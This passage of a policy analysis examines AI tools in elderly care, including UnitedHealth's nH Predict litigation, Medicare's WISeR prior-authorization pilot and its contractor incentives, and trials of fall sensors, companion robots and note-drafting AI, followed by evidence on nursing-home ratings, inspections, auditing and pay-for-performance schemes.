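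| All Medicare Advantage plans, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 10% | 80% |

The true error rate could be almost anywhere in these ranges. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, which would make the true rate lower than the rate on appeal. But people who are exhausted or have dementia may not appeal even with a strong case. For an insurer, the low appeal rate matters more than the error rate. If 10% of refusals are eventually reversed, the insurer keeps the savings from the other 90%, including any that were mistaken.

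*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026) also cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth denied 8.7% of claims for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. nH Predict may explain part of the rise, but naviHealth's reviewers arrived together with the tool in July 2019, so the figures can't separate their effects. The pandemic also changed who went to hospital in those years. The denial rates also cover rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use the tool. The plaintiffs allege that individual patients lost coverage after about 8 to 19 days although their doctors wanted them to stay, but either a rigid tool or strict human reviewers could have produced that pattern.

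### What UnitedHealth must hand over

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about members' care. A jury could find that the company broke this promise without deciding whether any patient needed more days of care. It could also find that the company kept it even if its doctors were too strict.

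On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge decided which documents the plaintiffs may see. The table summarises the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, its goals, its expected benefits and who developed it | Its data, rules, source code and medical guidelines |
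| Money | Projected savings on post-acute care, and related papers on the purchase of naviHealth | Company-wide value, revenue and profit |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of other employees |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

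Some of these records go back to 2017, before UnitedHealth used the tool. The company called them irrelevant, but the judge wanted the plaintiffs to be able to compare incentives and denials before and after the company started using it. That comparison could show whether the alleged target existed, how managers enforced it and whether anyone expected it to save money. Without the data and rules, the plaintiffs will find it much harder to test whether the predictions were too short, or shorter for some kinds of patients than for others.

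ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary, says that the documents UnitedHealth must produce won't be publicly available, although parts may surface in later filings. It adds that UnitedHealth must identify the staff involved in denying coverage to 300 potential class members. Those employees could eventually testify about how much freedom they had.

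On September 4, 2026, UnitedHealth Group denied the paragraph alleging the 1% target, along with nearly every other accusation, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). A single sentence covers both the target and the discipline, so it is unclear whether the company denies having any target or only the one described. The company admits that Lokken had the fractures, that someone appealed on his behalf and that it did not cover his care after the coverage denial.

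The new answer also raises a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. The defence matters here because one measure of the plaintiffs' losses, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), is the extra amount that members paid for plans that promised human decisions and allegedly delivered automated ones. The plaintiffs argued that UnitedHealth had raised the defence too late. The magistrate judge allowed it on September 1 in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), which also gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts. If the defence succeeds, it could eliminate much of the money at stake without the court deciding how nH Predict affected patients.

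No court had certified a class when UnitedHealth filed its answer. In May 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) scheduled the arguments about certification to run into spring 2027 and set the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. The September extension may push those dates back.

### WISeR and pay for unpaid requests

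Traditional Medicare used to require advance approval for very few services. In January 2026 CMS began a pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. It covers certain services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, some implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. Doctors can ask for approval beforehand; otherwise, a contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The contractors use AI to compare the patient's records with Medicare's existing coverage rules.

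In this case the incentive is part of the published design. A contractor earns a share of what Medicare saves on requests that end unpaid. In simplified form:

contractor's fee = share × price of the services in requests that end unpaid × quality adjustment

Under this formula, the contractor earns nothing for approving a request, however quickly and accurately it does so. As safeguards, CMS requires a clinician to review a request before the contractor denies it, withholds the fee if the patient or doctor wins an appeal, and bases the contractor's pay partly on the quality of its work.

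The rule about appeals protects patients less than it seems to. Suppose a contractor wrongly denies a procedure, and its share on the unpaid procedure is $500. If patients appealed and won as often as they do in Medicare Advantage, about 10% of wrong denials would be reversed, and the contractor could expect to keep about $450. If half of wrongly denied patients appealed and won, it could still expect to keep $250. If all of them did, it would keep nothing, the same as if it had approved the request. Apart from the cost of handling appeals, the contractor loses money on a wrong denial only if the quality adjustment catches the mistake and is large enough.

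Clinician review is a safeguard if the clinician has time to read the records and feels free to disagree with the software. But the clinician works for the contractor, which earns less when she approves more care. NaviHealth's coordinators are in a similar position, since their employer is also paid to reduce spending. CMS tells critics that the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged, so a patient who qualified before still qualifies. The written rules are the same, but the contractors now decide whether a patient's records satisfy them.

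Warning letters from CMS, released in October 2026, suggest that the agency does more than collect the savings. A warning letter can identify a contractor's failing while there is still time to correct it. The lawsuit over nH Predict, by contrast, had been running for more than two years when the judge settled which documents the plaintiffs could see. But a letter about poor work doesn't establish how many patients went without care they needed.

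Denial rates by contractor are also hard to interpret, because each contractor covers a different state. A high rate could mean that the contractor is too strict, or that doctors in that state order more unnecessary procedures or send incomplete records. A low rate could mean that doctors have stopped submitting requests. Finding out which contractor makes the most mistakes would require giving all six the same requests and having independent doctors judge each one.

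### When less care is not harm

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett reported in *JAMA* in October 2026 that use of the targeted services fell by about 15% to 20% under WISeR. Unlike denial rates, this measure also captures services that doctors no longer request. The decline shows that the pilot changed what patients received, but it does not establish whether they were worse off.

Some of the targeted services do little for many of the people who get them. In randomised trials, keyhole surgery for knee arthritis relieved pain little or no better than a sham operation. A patient who avoids it is spared the risk of infection, a recovery period and her share of the bill. In credence-goods terms, she has avoided overtreatment. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to provide too many. A payer that never checked would leave patients exposed to overtreatment.

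Suppose doctors in one area used to perform 1,000 of these procedures a year and now perform 800, and that 300 of the original 1,000 patients benefited. If the contractor screened out only people who would have gained nothing, all 300 still benefit and the 200 who go without the procedure are better off. If it denied requests at random, about 60 people lost a useful treatment. Medicare's spending and the number of procedures fall by the same amount in both cases. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow the patients who went without and compare their pain, infected wounds and hospital stays with those of similar patients in other states.

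The same reasoning applies to nH Predict, since a shorter stay may mean that a recovered woman got home sooner, which most people prefer. It applies less to Brookdale's showers, because washing is rarely a low-value service. The presumption that less care is harmless should be weakest for basic help with daily life, which is most of what long-stay residents receive.

### From documents to numbers

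Internal documents are good evidence of how a tool affects care because people wrote them for colleagues to use, rather than for a court. Rubin's email shows that Brookdale capped increases, whether or not the former managers who spoke to the Post had a grudge. A pay plan can show what a company rewards, and a savings forecast can show what its executives hoped for. Intent is hard to prove without such documents, because a study of falls or deaths could not show that somebody chose to limit increases but not cuts.

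These records are much weaker evidence of how often people come to harm. The Post interviewed more than 35 current and former employees of a company with 652 homes, but satisfied employees seldom contact reporters, so the interviews may overstate harm. The records may also understate it, because a resident with dementia and no family is unlikely to sue, and nobody may ever learn that she was given wipes instead of showers. We can't assume that these biases cancel out.

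The documents also don't show what would have happened without the tools. Brookdale was losing money and might have cut staff anyway, perhaps more in some homes than it did using the formula. Without nH Predict, naviHealth's coordinators would still have set review dates, and its doctors would still have ended some patients' coverage. But Brookdale's homes switched to Service Alignment at different times, so its payroll and incident reports might show whether falls rose in the homes that switched first, before the others followed.

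## Trials and field studies of AI and robots in care homes

Brookdale's formula and nH Predict helped managers and insurers decide how much care to provide. Vendors market other tools as improving the care itself, and the case for these is strong. An aide who makes four five-minute checks a night sees a resident for twenty minutes, while a sensor can monitor her all night. *Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls* (Sawadogo, Nys and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of nursing home falls happen at night and many go unnoticed. A fall that leaves someone on the floor for over an hour raises their risk of dying in the next six months by half.

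Software can detect problems that staff miss. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, a small study of people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, documented 74 falls within a camera's view. The facility's reports included 21 of them, and the AI detected 39. Continuous records of sleep, weight and pulse might reveal the kinds of illness that Danish homes seem to have missed after they lost nurses, and software that drafts notes could give aides more time with residents. The strength of the evidence for these benefits varies considerably by use.

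### Care robots in Japan

Japan's government defines a robot as a device that senses something, makes a decision and acts on it, so the term covers bed sensors as well as machines that lift people. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, analysed a 2017 survey of 857 nonprofit nursing homes, 26% of which had a robot, most commonly a monitoring device. Homes with robots were larger and more likely to have a personnel manager, so a simple comparison between homes with and without robots would partly reflect good management.

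To avoid this problem, the researchers used subsidies much as the buyout study used distance. From 2015, some prefectures (Japan's regional governments) paid about half the price of a robot, up to roughly $1,000. Each prefecture planned how many robots to subsidise, from none to more than one per home. Labour markets looked similar in prefectures with and without subsidies, so a home's location probably affected the size of its staff only by changing its chance of having a robot. One extra planned robot per home raised that chance by 43 percentage points.

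By this method, having a robot increased the number of care workers by 28%, nurses by 39% and all staff by 26%. The whole increase was in temporary or part-time staff. Homes with robots were also 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping staff, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 50 points.

These effects are too large to take at face value. The average home had 80 staff, so a 26% increase means about 21 more people, although the robots may have been only a few bed sensors. The method also magnifies small errors. A home's chance of having a robot is about 9 percentage points higher in a prefecture that planned one robot for every five homes than in one that planned none, so a 26% effect corresponds to a difference of only about 2% in staff between the two prefectures. Anything else that caused a 2% difference would look like a large effect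 of robots. An earlier version of the analysis, which Stanford HAI summarises, also used the subsidies but found little effect on overall staffing and higher turnover among regular care workers.

The survey counted employees rather than hours worked, so a home that replaced one full-time aide with two part-time ones would show a higher headcount even if residents got no more care. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether staffing per resident rose or fell. The safest conclusion is that early robots didn't lead to large job losses in nonprofit homes that were nearly full and short of workers. A Stanford institute and Japanese public research grants funded the study.

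The evidence on residents comes from separate surveys in 2020 and 2022. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) found that homes used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers as they adopted robots. *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a summary by the think tank ITIF, reports a 26% drop in pressure ulcers and a 7% drop in night-time falls. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's summary for the Cato Institute, however, cautions that robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more.

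These results are correlations, and staffing changed along with the technology. Homes that doubled their monitoring robots had about 3% more care staff, although ITIF also reports a 3% drop in full-time care workers. *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, which draws on surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese homes, found fewer ulcers in homes with more staff per resident, but no link between staffing and restraints. Extra staff could therefore explain some of the improvement in ulcers, but are less likely to explain the drop in restraints. It is also plausible that monitoring reduces the use of restraints, because staff who know at once when a resident gets up have less reason to restrain her.

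### Fall detection

The French trial by Sawadogo and colleagues is the most direct test of night monitoring in nursing homes, though it ran from 2012 to 2017 and used the technology of that time. The researchers randomly assigned 213 residents of three homes to have a detection system in their room or not. The residents were 88 on average, and their average score on a standard cognitive test suggested dementia. The system ran from 8 p.m. to 7 a.m. and alerted staff when it detected a fall. A geriatrician could later review how the fall happened and change the resident's care.

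| Over 12 months | System in room (104 residents) | No system (109 residents) |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with a serious fall | 20% | 33% |
| Falls in the morning or afternoon | 47 | 90 |
| Falls in the evening | 7 | 6 |
| Falls at night | 58 | 76 |

The difference in falls was largest during the day, when the system was off. Doctors may have used what they learned from night falls to prevent daytime falls too. But staff knew who had the system, and Sawadogo and colleagues suspect that sceptical staff watched the other residents more closely and so recorded more of their falls. Also, 31 people left the monitored group early, mostly because they died, compared with 18 in the other group, and residents who left early had less time in which to fall. Among residents who completed the year, 48% of those with the system fell at least once, compared with 66% of those without it, so early departures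 don't explain the whole difference.

The researchers left time on the floor out of their definition of a serious fall, because nobody could know how long residents without the system had lain there. That is unfortunate, since faster rescue is the most direct benefit of a fall detector. The researchers report no funding and no conflicts of interest. They present the system, which a French company now sells, as a complement to night staff.

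Other studies are less encouraging. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 review covering hospitals and long-term care, found that of the nine detection-system studies that counted falls, only one showed a significant reduction. None of the four that looked at injuries showed a significant reduction in them. Part of the problem is that some studies record few falls. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* compared matched hospital patients and found that six of 17 falls under AI monitoring caused a notable injury, against four of 20 without it. Those figures are compatible with either benefit or harm.

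False alarms are a more practical worry. In the study of people with Parkinson's-type conditions, the AI gave 86 alerts in 267 days of observation, and 47 of them were false. If each of those days covered one person, a home with 83 residents would get about 15 false alerts a day. Most residents fall much less often than the people in that study. If they fell 1.58 times a year, as unmonitored residents did in the French trial, the system would catch a real fall about every five days, and staff would answer roughly 75 false alerts for each real one. This estimate is probably too high, because people with movement disorders may set off more false alerts than others. An update raised the share of falls the system caught from 40% to 68%, but more than half of its alerts were still false.

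Sawadogo and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which only 12% of nursing home professionals considered a fall-detection system a support in their work, and 76% would not buy one for a relative. The reason given in the survey was false alarms.

The French trial had several privacy safeguards. Staff saw only a still image, and the system switched off when they registered their presence in the room. A committee had to approve any viewing of the recorded sequence. Residents or their representatives consented in writing, and the researchers excluded people in shared rooms if a roommate objected. That last rule would make it harder for a home to install cameras throughout a building to save on night staff.

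### Companion robots

Trials of companion robots often include people with dementia. One of the best-known robots is PARO, a furry seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it or talks to it. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, tested it in 2019 and 2020 with 85 residents of six Japanese group homes for people with dementia. They randomly assigned each home to either one or three one-hour sessions a week for a month. Staff put the seal on a table in the common room and otherwise left residents to interact with it on their own.

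In a trial of PARO, a robotic seal, staff's distress at residents' symptoms fell by 3.3 points more with three sessions a week than with one, on a scale that runs to 60. The symptoms, which include agitation, fell by 2 points more on a 36-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial had no group without a robot, and the residents who saw it more often had milder symptoms from the start. Care staff supplied the scores and knew how often the robot came. They may also have felt less burdened because residents were busy for three hours a week. The pandemic ended the trial well short of the planned 147 participants. PARO's developer co-wrote the paper but took no part in choosing the homes or in collecting and analysing the data.

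Families consented on behalf of the residents, and the researchers also asked the residents where possible. Staff excluded anyone who disliked the robot seal. The homes didn't permit cameras, so the researchers used sound recordings to check the sessions.

Earlier evidence on agitation is mixed. *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care* lists a 2020 pilot trial of the companion robot PARO by Pu and colleagues with 43 residents who had dementia and chronic pain. The residents needed fewer extra doses of medication, but their agitation did not change significantly. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of another companion robot, Kabochan, with 103 nursing home residents. Staff distress fell while residents had the robot, and symptoms returned after the researchers took it away.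 This return makes it less likely that the improvement was due to chance or to staff getting used to the residents.

A robot programme can also help for reasons that have little to do with the robot. *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression* (Lim and Oh, 2025) reports a trial in which 33 day-centre users with dementia had twelve 50-minute sessions with the robot. Their cognitive scores rose by 3.9 points, while those of 33 people in usual care hardly changed. But the comparison group had no extra activity, so twelve sessions of cards or singing might have helped as much.

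Loneliness is the most obvious problem for companion systems to address, yet the 2026 review found that studies of people with dementia rarely measured it. Some of the more promising results come from people who live at home. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study in which 30 older people living alone with an AI care robot became less lonely and depressed than 30 without one. *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 73 lonely people in and around Tokyo. The robot passed on conversations with human operators and relatives, so the trial could not show whether a machine can replace human company. To study residents with dementia, researchers would need a way to recognise loneliness in someone who can't fill in a questionnaire.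 They would also need to record whether staff and family spend less time with a resident once she has a robot.

### Drafting care notes

Koeszegi (2026) describes an AI prototype that turns audio recordings of care workers and residents into draft notes. Over 15 months, 24 care workers and 19 residents of Austrian nursing homes took part in its design and testing. The team tried it on four staged interactions, then on 40 real ones. Every summary contained information useful for the record, but the summaries also contained inaccurate or irrelevant material, including conclusions that the conversation didn't support.

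This was a design project rather than a trial, so it can't show whether the tool saved time or whether any time saved went to residents. The time saved depends on how carefully workers check the drafts. A worker who reads the draft straight after the visit will probably spot a wrong inference quickly, but one who approves twenty drafts at the end of a night shift may miss it, and the error then becomes part of the evidence that inspectors and payers use. A home that cuts staff because it assumes the tool will write the notes makes careless approval more likely.

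The team discovered some requirements, particularly about privacy and autonomy, only when they used the prototype in real care. The recordings also affected how workers and residents dealt with each other. Much of what people say during washing or toileting is private, and a resident may stop confiding in an aide who carries a microphone.

### Japan's tests with fewer staff

In most of these trials, homes kept their existing staff and added technology. An owner short of money may buy the same sensor to employ fewer people, and the results no longer apply if too few aides are left to answer its alarms.

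Japan has come closest to testing whether technology can replace care workers. In 2021 the care company SOMPO Care proposed that homes with enough technology be allowed to go below the legal minimum of one care worker or nurse for every three residents. The Cabinet Office's *高齢者施設における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化に関する検討状況* (2023), a progress report on the proposal, gives results from 17 test homes. Twelve homes belonging to one company went from 2.49 to 2.88 residents per worker, and five others went from 2.73 to 2.86. Only six of the 17 ended with more than three residents per worker, so most never tested staffing below the minimum.

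Since fiscal 2024, fee-charging homes that meet certain conditions may employ 0.9 workers for every three residents instead of one. A home must first try out its new methods for at least three months and show, among other things, that staff spend a larger share of their time on care and that residents are no less satisfied. It must also ask residents about monitoring devices beforehand, and may switch a device off for someone who objects. The home must still meet the normal minimum during the trial, so it has to show that fewer staff would be enough without testing the lower staffing level.

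The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *介護テクノロジー等による生産性向上の取組に関する調査及び効果測定事業 報告書* (2026) describes how 12 homes protected residents during further tests. The homes left some staff out of the staffing ratio. These staff stood aside or did other work, but could step in when several residents called at once. This gave the homes a reserve of staff that they might not keep after the tests. The tests compared each home only with its own past and had no control group.

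An earlier report from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, from March 2025, estimates how many more residents one worker could look after at night in eight nursing homes with sensors on every bed.

| Test | Homes | Change in residents per night worker |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023, colleague on standby | 3 | +40%, +56%, +88% |
| Fiscal 2024, colleague on standby | 3 | +2%, +6%, +16% |
| Fiscal 2024, nobody on standby | 2 | −25%, +31% |

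The ministry gives the average as about 30%, but the five newer homes averaged 6%. In the home with the negative figure, staff spent more time per resident than before.

The ministry also asked eight group homes for people with dementia to cover two units with 1.6 night workers instead of two, by lengthening breaks. Only one managed it. In the other seven, residents became frailer and needed more watching and hands-on care. The successful home cut the time for rounds and direct care from 218 to 173 minutes per ten-hour shift. Its staff rated more residents as cheerful, but worried about what would happen if several residents woke at once or if one needed help on another floor.

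Across the night tests, scheduled room visits fell from 7.3 to 4.0 per resident per night, while checks of incontinence pads rose from 0.5 to 0.8. Staff said the sensors sometimes prompted them to visit more. Monitoring ought to work this way, reducing needless visits and increasing useful ones. Ratings of residents' wellbeing are less reassuring. Staff gave 65% of 126 residents a score of at least 14 out of 25 before the tests, but only about half afterwards. The residents' ability to look after themselves declined over the same months, which may explain the drop, but the tests had no control group, so the cause is unclear.

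Japan's Digital Agency publishes the staffing ratio as a measure of the results of efforts to raise productivity in care. Neither this ratio nor hours per resident day can show whether sensors saved work or residents received less care.

### What a trial of replacement would measure

A proper test would randomly assign whole homes to usual staffing, usual staffing with AI, or reduced staffing with AI. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the technology, and comparing the last two would show the effect of cutting staff. The comparison between the first and third groups matters most to residents, but existing trials rarely make it. Homes in the third group would have to actually cut staff, and the researchers would have to count the hours of anyone on standby.

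Researchers would need payroll hours for each type of worker and the time from each alert to someone's arrival, especially when two alerts coincide. They would also need to measure what a fall sensor can't detect, such as how long residents lie wet, how often somebody turns them, and how much they drink. The vendor's logs aren't enough, because they record only what the system noticed. Outside nurses who don't know which homes cut staff should examine residents for sores. Researchers can get deaths and hospital admissions from public records. A trial should last at least a year, since aides who answer too many alarms may take months to quit, and it should track whom homes admit, in case they start turning away people who are hard to monitor.

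A trial measuring deaths would also have to be large. In the French trial, 18% of residents died within the year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 18% to 20%, about the increase estimated after private equity buyouts, researchers would need roughly 6,000 residents in each group. That would fill more than 70 homes of 83 residents per group, and because residents of the same home share its staff and its problems, the trial would need even more. A smaller trial could still detect changes in sores, time on the floor or waiting times.

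Owners already take staff away from people who can't object, and they do it without a trial, although doing so in a trial may seem unethical. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* offers a useful model from hospitals, where researchers reduced or removed bed alarms on 18 wards at randomly chosen times and tracked falls, injuries, pressure sores and sleep. A chain that had already decided to replace night aides with sensors could let researchers choose the order in which its homes switch, and let an independent committee halt the switch if more residents die.

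## Whether ratings, inspections, payment rules and staffing floors improved care

Until somebody runs such a trial, residents depend on existing government protections. American governments have published ratings, inspected and fined homes, paid bonuses and set minimum staffing levels. Researchers have evaluated most of these measures, usually by comparing homes that faced a new rule with homes that didn't.

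### Star ratings

The federal government has published quality figures for nursing homes since 2002. The first version was a long list of measures, and families made little use of it. In December 2008 the government began rating each home from one to five stars. These ratings can help families choose better homes, and homes that fear losing business have a reason to improve.

Families responded to nursing homes' star ratings. After the ratings were introduced, one-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained over 6%, while homes in between changed little, according to a study by Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Daniel Polsky, as summarised by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. *Consumer Response To Composite Ratings Of Nursing Home Quality* (Perraillon, Konetzka and colleagues, 2019) used a stricter test, comparing homes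 that had just scored enough for an extra star with homes that had just missed it. Such homes are nearly identical, so a later difference is probably due to the star. The homes with the extra star gained more admissions over the next six months.

Ratings do not always have this effect. Medicare also gives stars to agencies that send nurses to people's homes. *Potentially More Out of Reach* found that the share of patients using high-quality agencies rose only from 47.2% to 47.7% afterwards. In nursing homes, a low rating does the owner little harm if families have no other home nearby to choose.

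The stars may also be a poor guide to what residents want. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Consumer Rankings*, ranked 10,676 homes by their stars and again by consumers' own values. Only about half had similar positions in both rankings. *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores* found that ratings based on complaint investigations differed considerably from the overall inspection stars, so a family relying on a good rating could miss a pattern of complaints. *Demystifying Quality Metrics* (2026) calls the stars unreliable because they add little information about performance for someone who already knows the underlying quality measures. That criticism is less damaging than it sounds, since the stars partly summarize those measures for families, most of whom will never read the measures themselves.

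A home can earn a star without improving care, by concentrating on whatever counts most or by reporting false figures. Private equity homes may have responded partly in this way to the staffing score, which counts registered nurses twice. But if the measure is something residents need, working towards it can help them. Federal rules require a registered nurse on duty for at least eight consecutive hours a day. In 2018, CMS announced that a home would lose a star from its staffing rating if it had seven or more days in a quarter without one. *Assessing the Impact of Enforcement and Compliance* found that both compliance and staffing rose. The rule had not changed, so some homes were evidently more concerned about losing a star than about breaking the rule.

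### Inspections and fines

Inspectors visit each nursing home about once a year. They don't announce the date, but a home inspected in March can be fairly sure it won't be inspected again that summer. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* found that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches. Patient mortality is highest when an inspection is least likely and staffing effort is weakest, according to UChicago Harris' *How Inspections Shape Life and Death*, a summary of the research.

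Chen and Dillender's *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* examines what nursing homes do during an inspection. They bring in more and better-qualified staff, admit fewer people and temporarily discharge more residents. Nearly all of this stops as soon as the inspectors leave, so inspectors see a home with more staff and fewer residents than usual. The drop in admissions also makes the mortality finding harder to interpret. People who have just left hospital are at high risk of dying, so a home that admits fewer of them will have fewer deaths for a while.

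Inspection results may be useful to families even if every home improves its care for the inspection. Chen and Dillender found that the results still predict which homes are better than others, although they probably don't reflect how good any home is on an ordinary day.

Making inspections harder to predict would be a cheap improvement. The model in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* suggests that it would increase homes' effort as much as 10% more inspections would, or roughly 1,500 more a year across the country. An irregular schedule means that some bad homes wait longer for a visit, but in the model this loss is very small. The estimate comes from a simulation, and no state has yet tested it by choosing inspection dates at random.

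An inspection that finds a problem can lead to a fine. The Rockefeller Institute's *Just a Slap on the Wrist?*, a policy brief from March 2026, reports that CMS imposed $204 million in fines in 2023, or about $14,000 per home. In the invented case, the home saved about $104,000 a year by halving the night checks. An owner who expected only the average fine, and only if inspectors noticed, would still expect to save far more than the fine.

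How much a home is fined also depends heavily on its state. Illinois and New York each had about 4.5% of the country's homes, but the Rockefeller Institute found that Illinois homes incurred almost $30 million in fines and New York homes $3.4 million, or roughly $44,000 and $5,000 per home. Illinois has severe staff shortages, so its homes may deserve more fines, but a ninefold difference is hard to explain by quality alone.

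Researchers largely don't know whether fines deter bad care, partly because CMS can also refuse payment or order extra monitoring, which makes the effect of a fine hard to isolate. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Patrick Schumacher on the Role Of Civil Monetary Penalties in the Regulation* describes the industry's objection that fines take money away from care in homes with thin margins. The hidden profits in Illinois weaken that objection for many owners, though some homes really are poor. The objection also supports making the owner pay, since residents suffer if the home covers a fine by cutting staff.

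### An auditor trial in Gujarat

Government inspectors at least don't work for the homes they inspect, whereas private auditors usually work for the firms they check. Brookdale also paid its outside specialist. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows how much this can matter. It reports a two-year trial of factory pollution audits that the researchers ran with the state pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

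Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which for most was less than a proper audit cost, so some auditors probably didn't take all the readings. The researchers randomly assigned half of 473 plants to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers chose the auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
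- A central pool paid a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors reported that 93% of plants that kept the old system met the limit for dust in boiler smoke. When engineers measured the dust themselves, they found that 59% of these plants exceeded the limit. Auditors had reported readings just under the limit for nearly three quarters of the plants, where a false reading attracts little attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

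The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so nobody knows which had the most effect. Plants also had good reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the trial, about one in ten had its water or electricity cut off for a violation, and the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. Honest auditing might achieve much less where the regulator rarely punishes anyone.

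Care is also harder to recheck than chimney smoke. An engineer can return to the same chimney, but a nurse who visits two weeks later can't tell whether an aide turned a resident on a particular night. The nurse could still check the resident for a pressure sore, weigh her or see how well she walks.

### Bonuses for better results

A trial in San Diego in the early 1980s used this kind of outside assessment to pay nursing homes for results. Researchers randomly split 36 for-profit homes into two matched groups and offered one group bonuses for residents on Medicaid (Norton 1992, *Incentive Regulation of Nursing Homes*). The ordinary rate was $36 a day whatever a resident needed, so homes had avoided people who needed a lot of help.

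| Bonus | What earned it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Taking a severely disabled resident | $5 a day, or $3 to $28 for those needing special nursing |
| Outcome | A chosen resident's health improving within 90 days | $126 to $370, once |
| Discharge | A chosen resident leaving promptly and staying out for 90 days | $60 to $230, once |

Homes nominated the residents for the second and third bonuses, but nurses hired by the researchers had to approve each choice and judge whether the resident had met the goal. A home therefore could not earn a bonus just by altering its own records.

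Homes in the bonus group admitted more people with severe disabilities. Their residents were more likely to return to their own homes or move to a facility with less nursing, and less likely to enter hospital or die. Stays were also much shorter, which freed beds for people waiting in hospital.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Norton first estimated it with a model that assumed a resident's future health depended only on her present health, but his later tests firmly rejected that assumption. Residents who got worse tended to return to their previous state, possibly because nurses had misjudged some of them. With only 18 homes in each group, a few unusually good ones could also have influenced the results.

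The payments for results were small. The researchers approved 150 residents for outcome bonuses and 113 for discharge bonuses. Even if every one had earned the maximum, the total would have been about $81,500, or $4,500 per home. The admission bonuses were worth more to homes, adding 14% to the daily rate for a severely disabled resident and up to 78% for some who needed special nursing. They may have produced much of the overall effect by paying for care that the flat rate didn't cover.

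Later programmes mostly did worse. Konetzka, Skira and Werner (2016), in *Incentive Design and Quality Improvements*, studied eight state Medicaid schemes that awarded homes points for staffing, inspection results and residents' health. The points earned homes a bonus of up to about 3% of the daily rate in Colorado and nearly 6% in Oklahoma. Giving a health outcome a large weight often improved it, but outcomes with small weights sometimes stayed the same or got worse. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts this, because staff move their effort to whatever pays more.

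Three of the states refused any bonus to homes with severe inspection failings, and this simpler rule reduced failings more than awarding points for having few of them. A manager can easily understand that one serious failing loses the home its whole bonus.

Medicare tried paying bonuses to nursing homes in Arizona, New York and Wisconsin. Healthcare Economist's *Another VBP fail* (2016) reports an evaluation by Grabowski and colleagues, which found that quality did not systematically improve. Administrators said they had changed little or nothing. Medicare saved money in two of the states for a year or two, but probably because unusually high costs tend to return to normal anyway.

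The national scheme that followed is the largest of its kind. Since 2019, Medicare has cut a home's payments by up to 2%, or raised them by up to 3%, depending on how many short-stay patients return to hospital within 30 days. Burke and co-authors examined nearly 17.4 million stays and found no reduction in returns to hospital, according to Penn LDI. Deaths didn't rise, so homes don't seem to have kept sick patients away from hospital to avoid a penalty.

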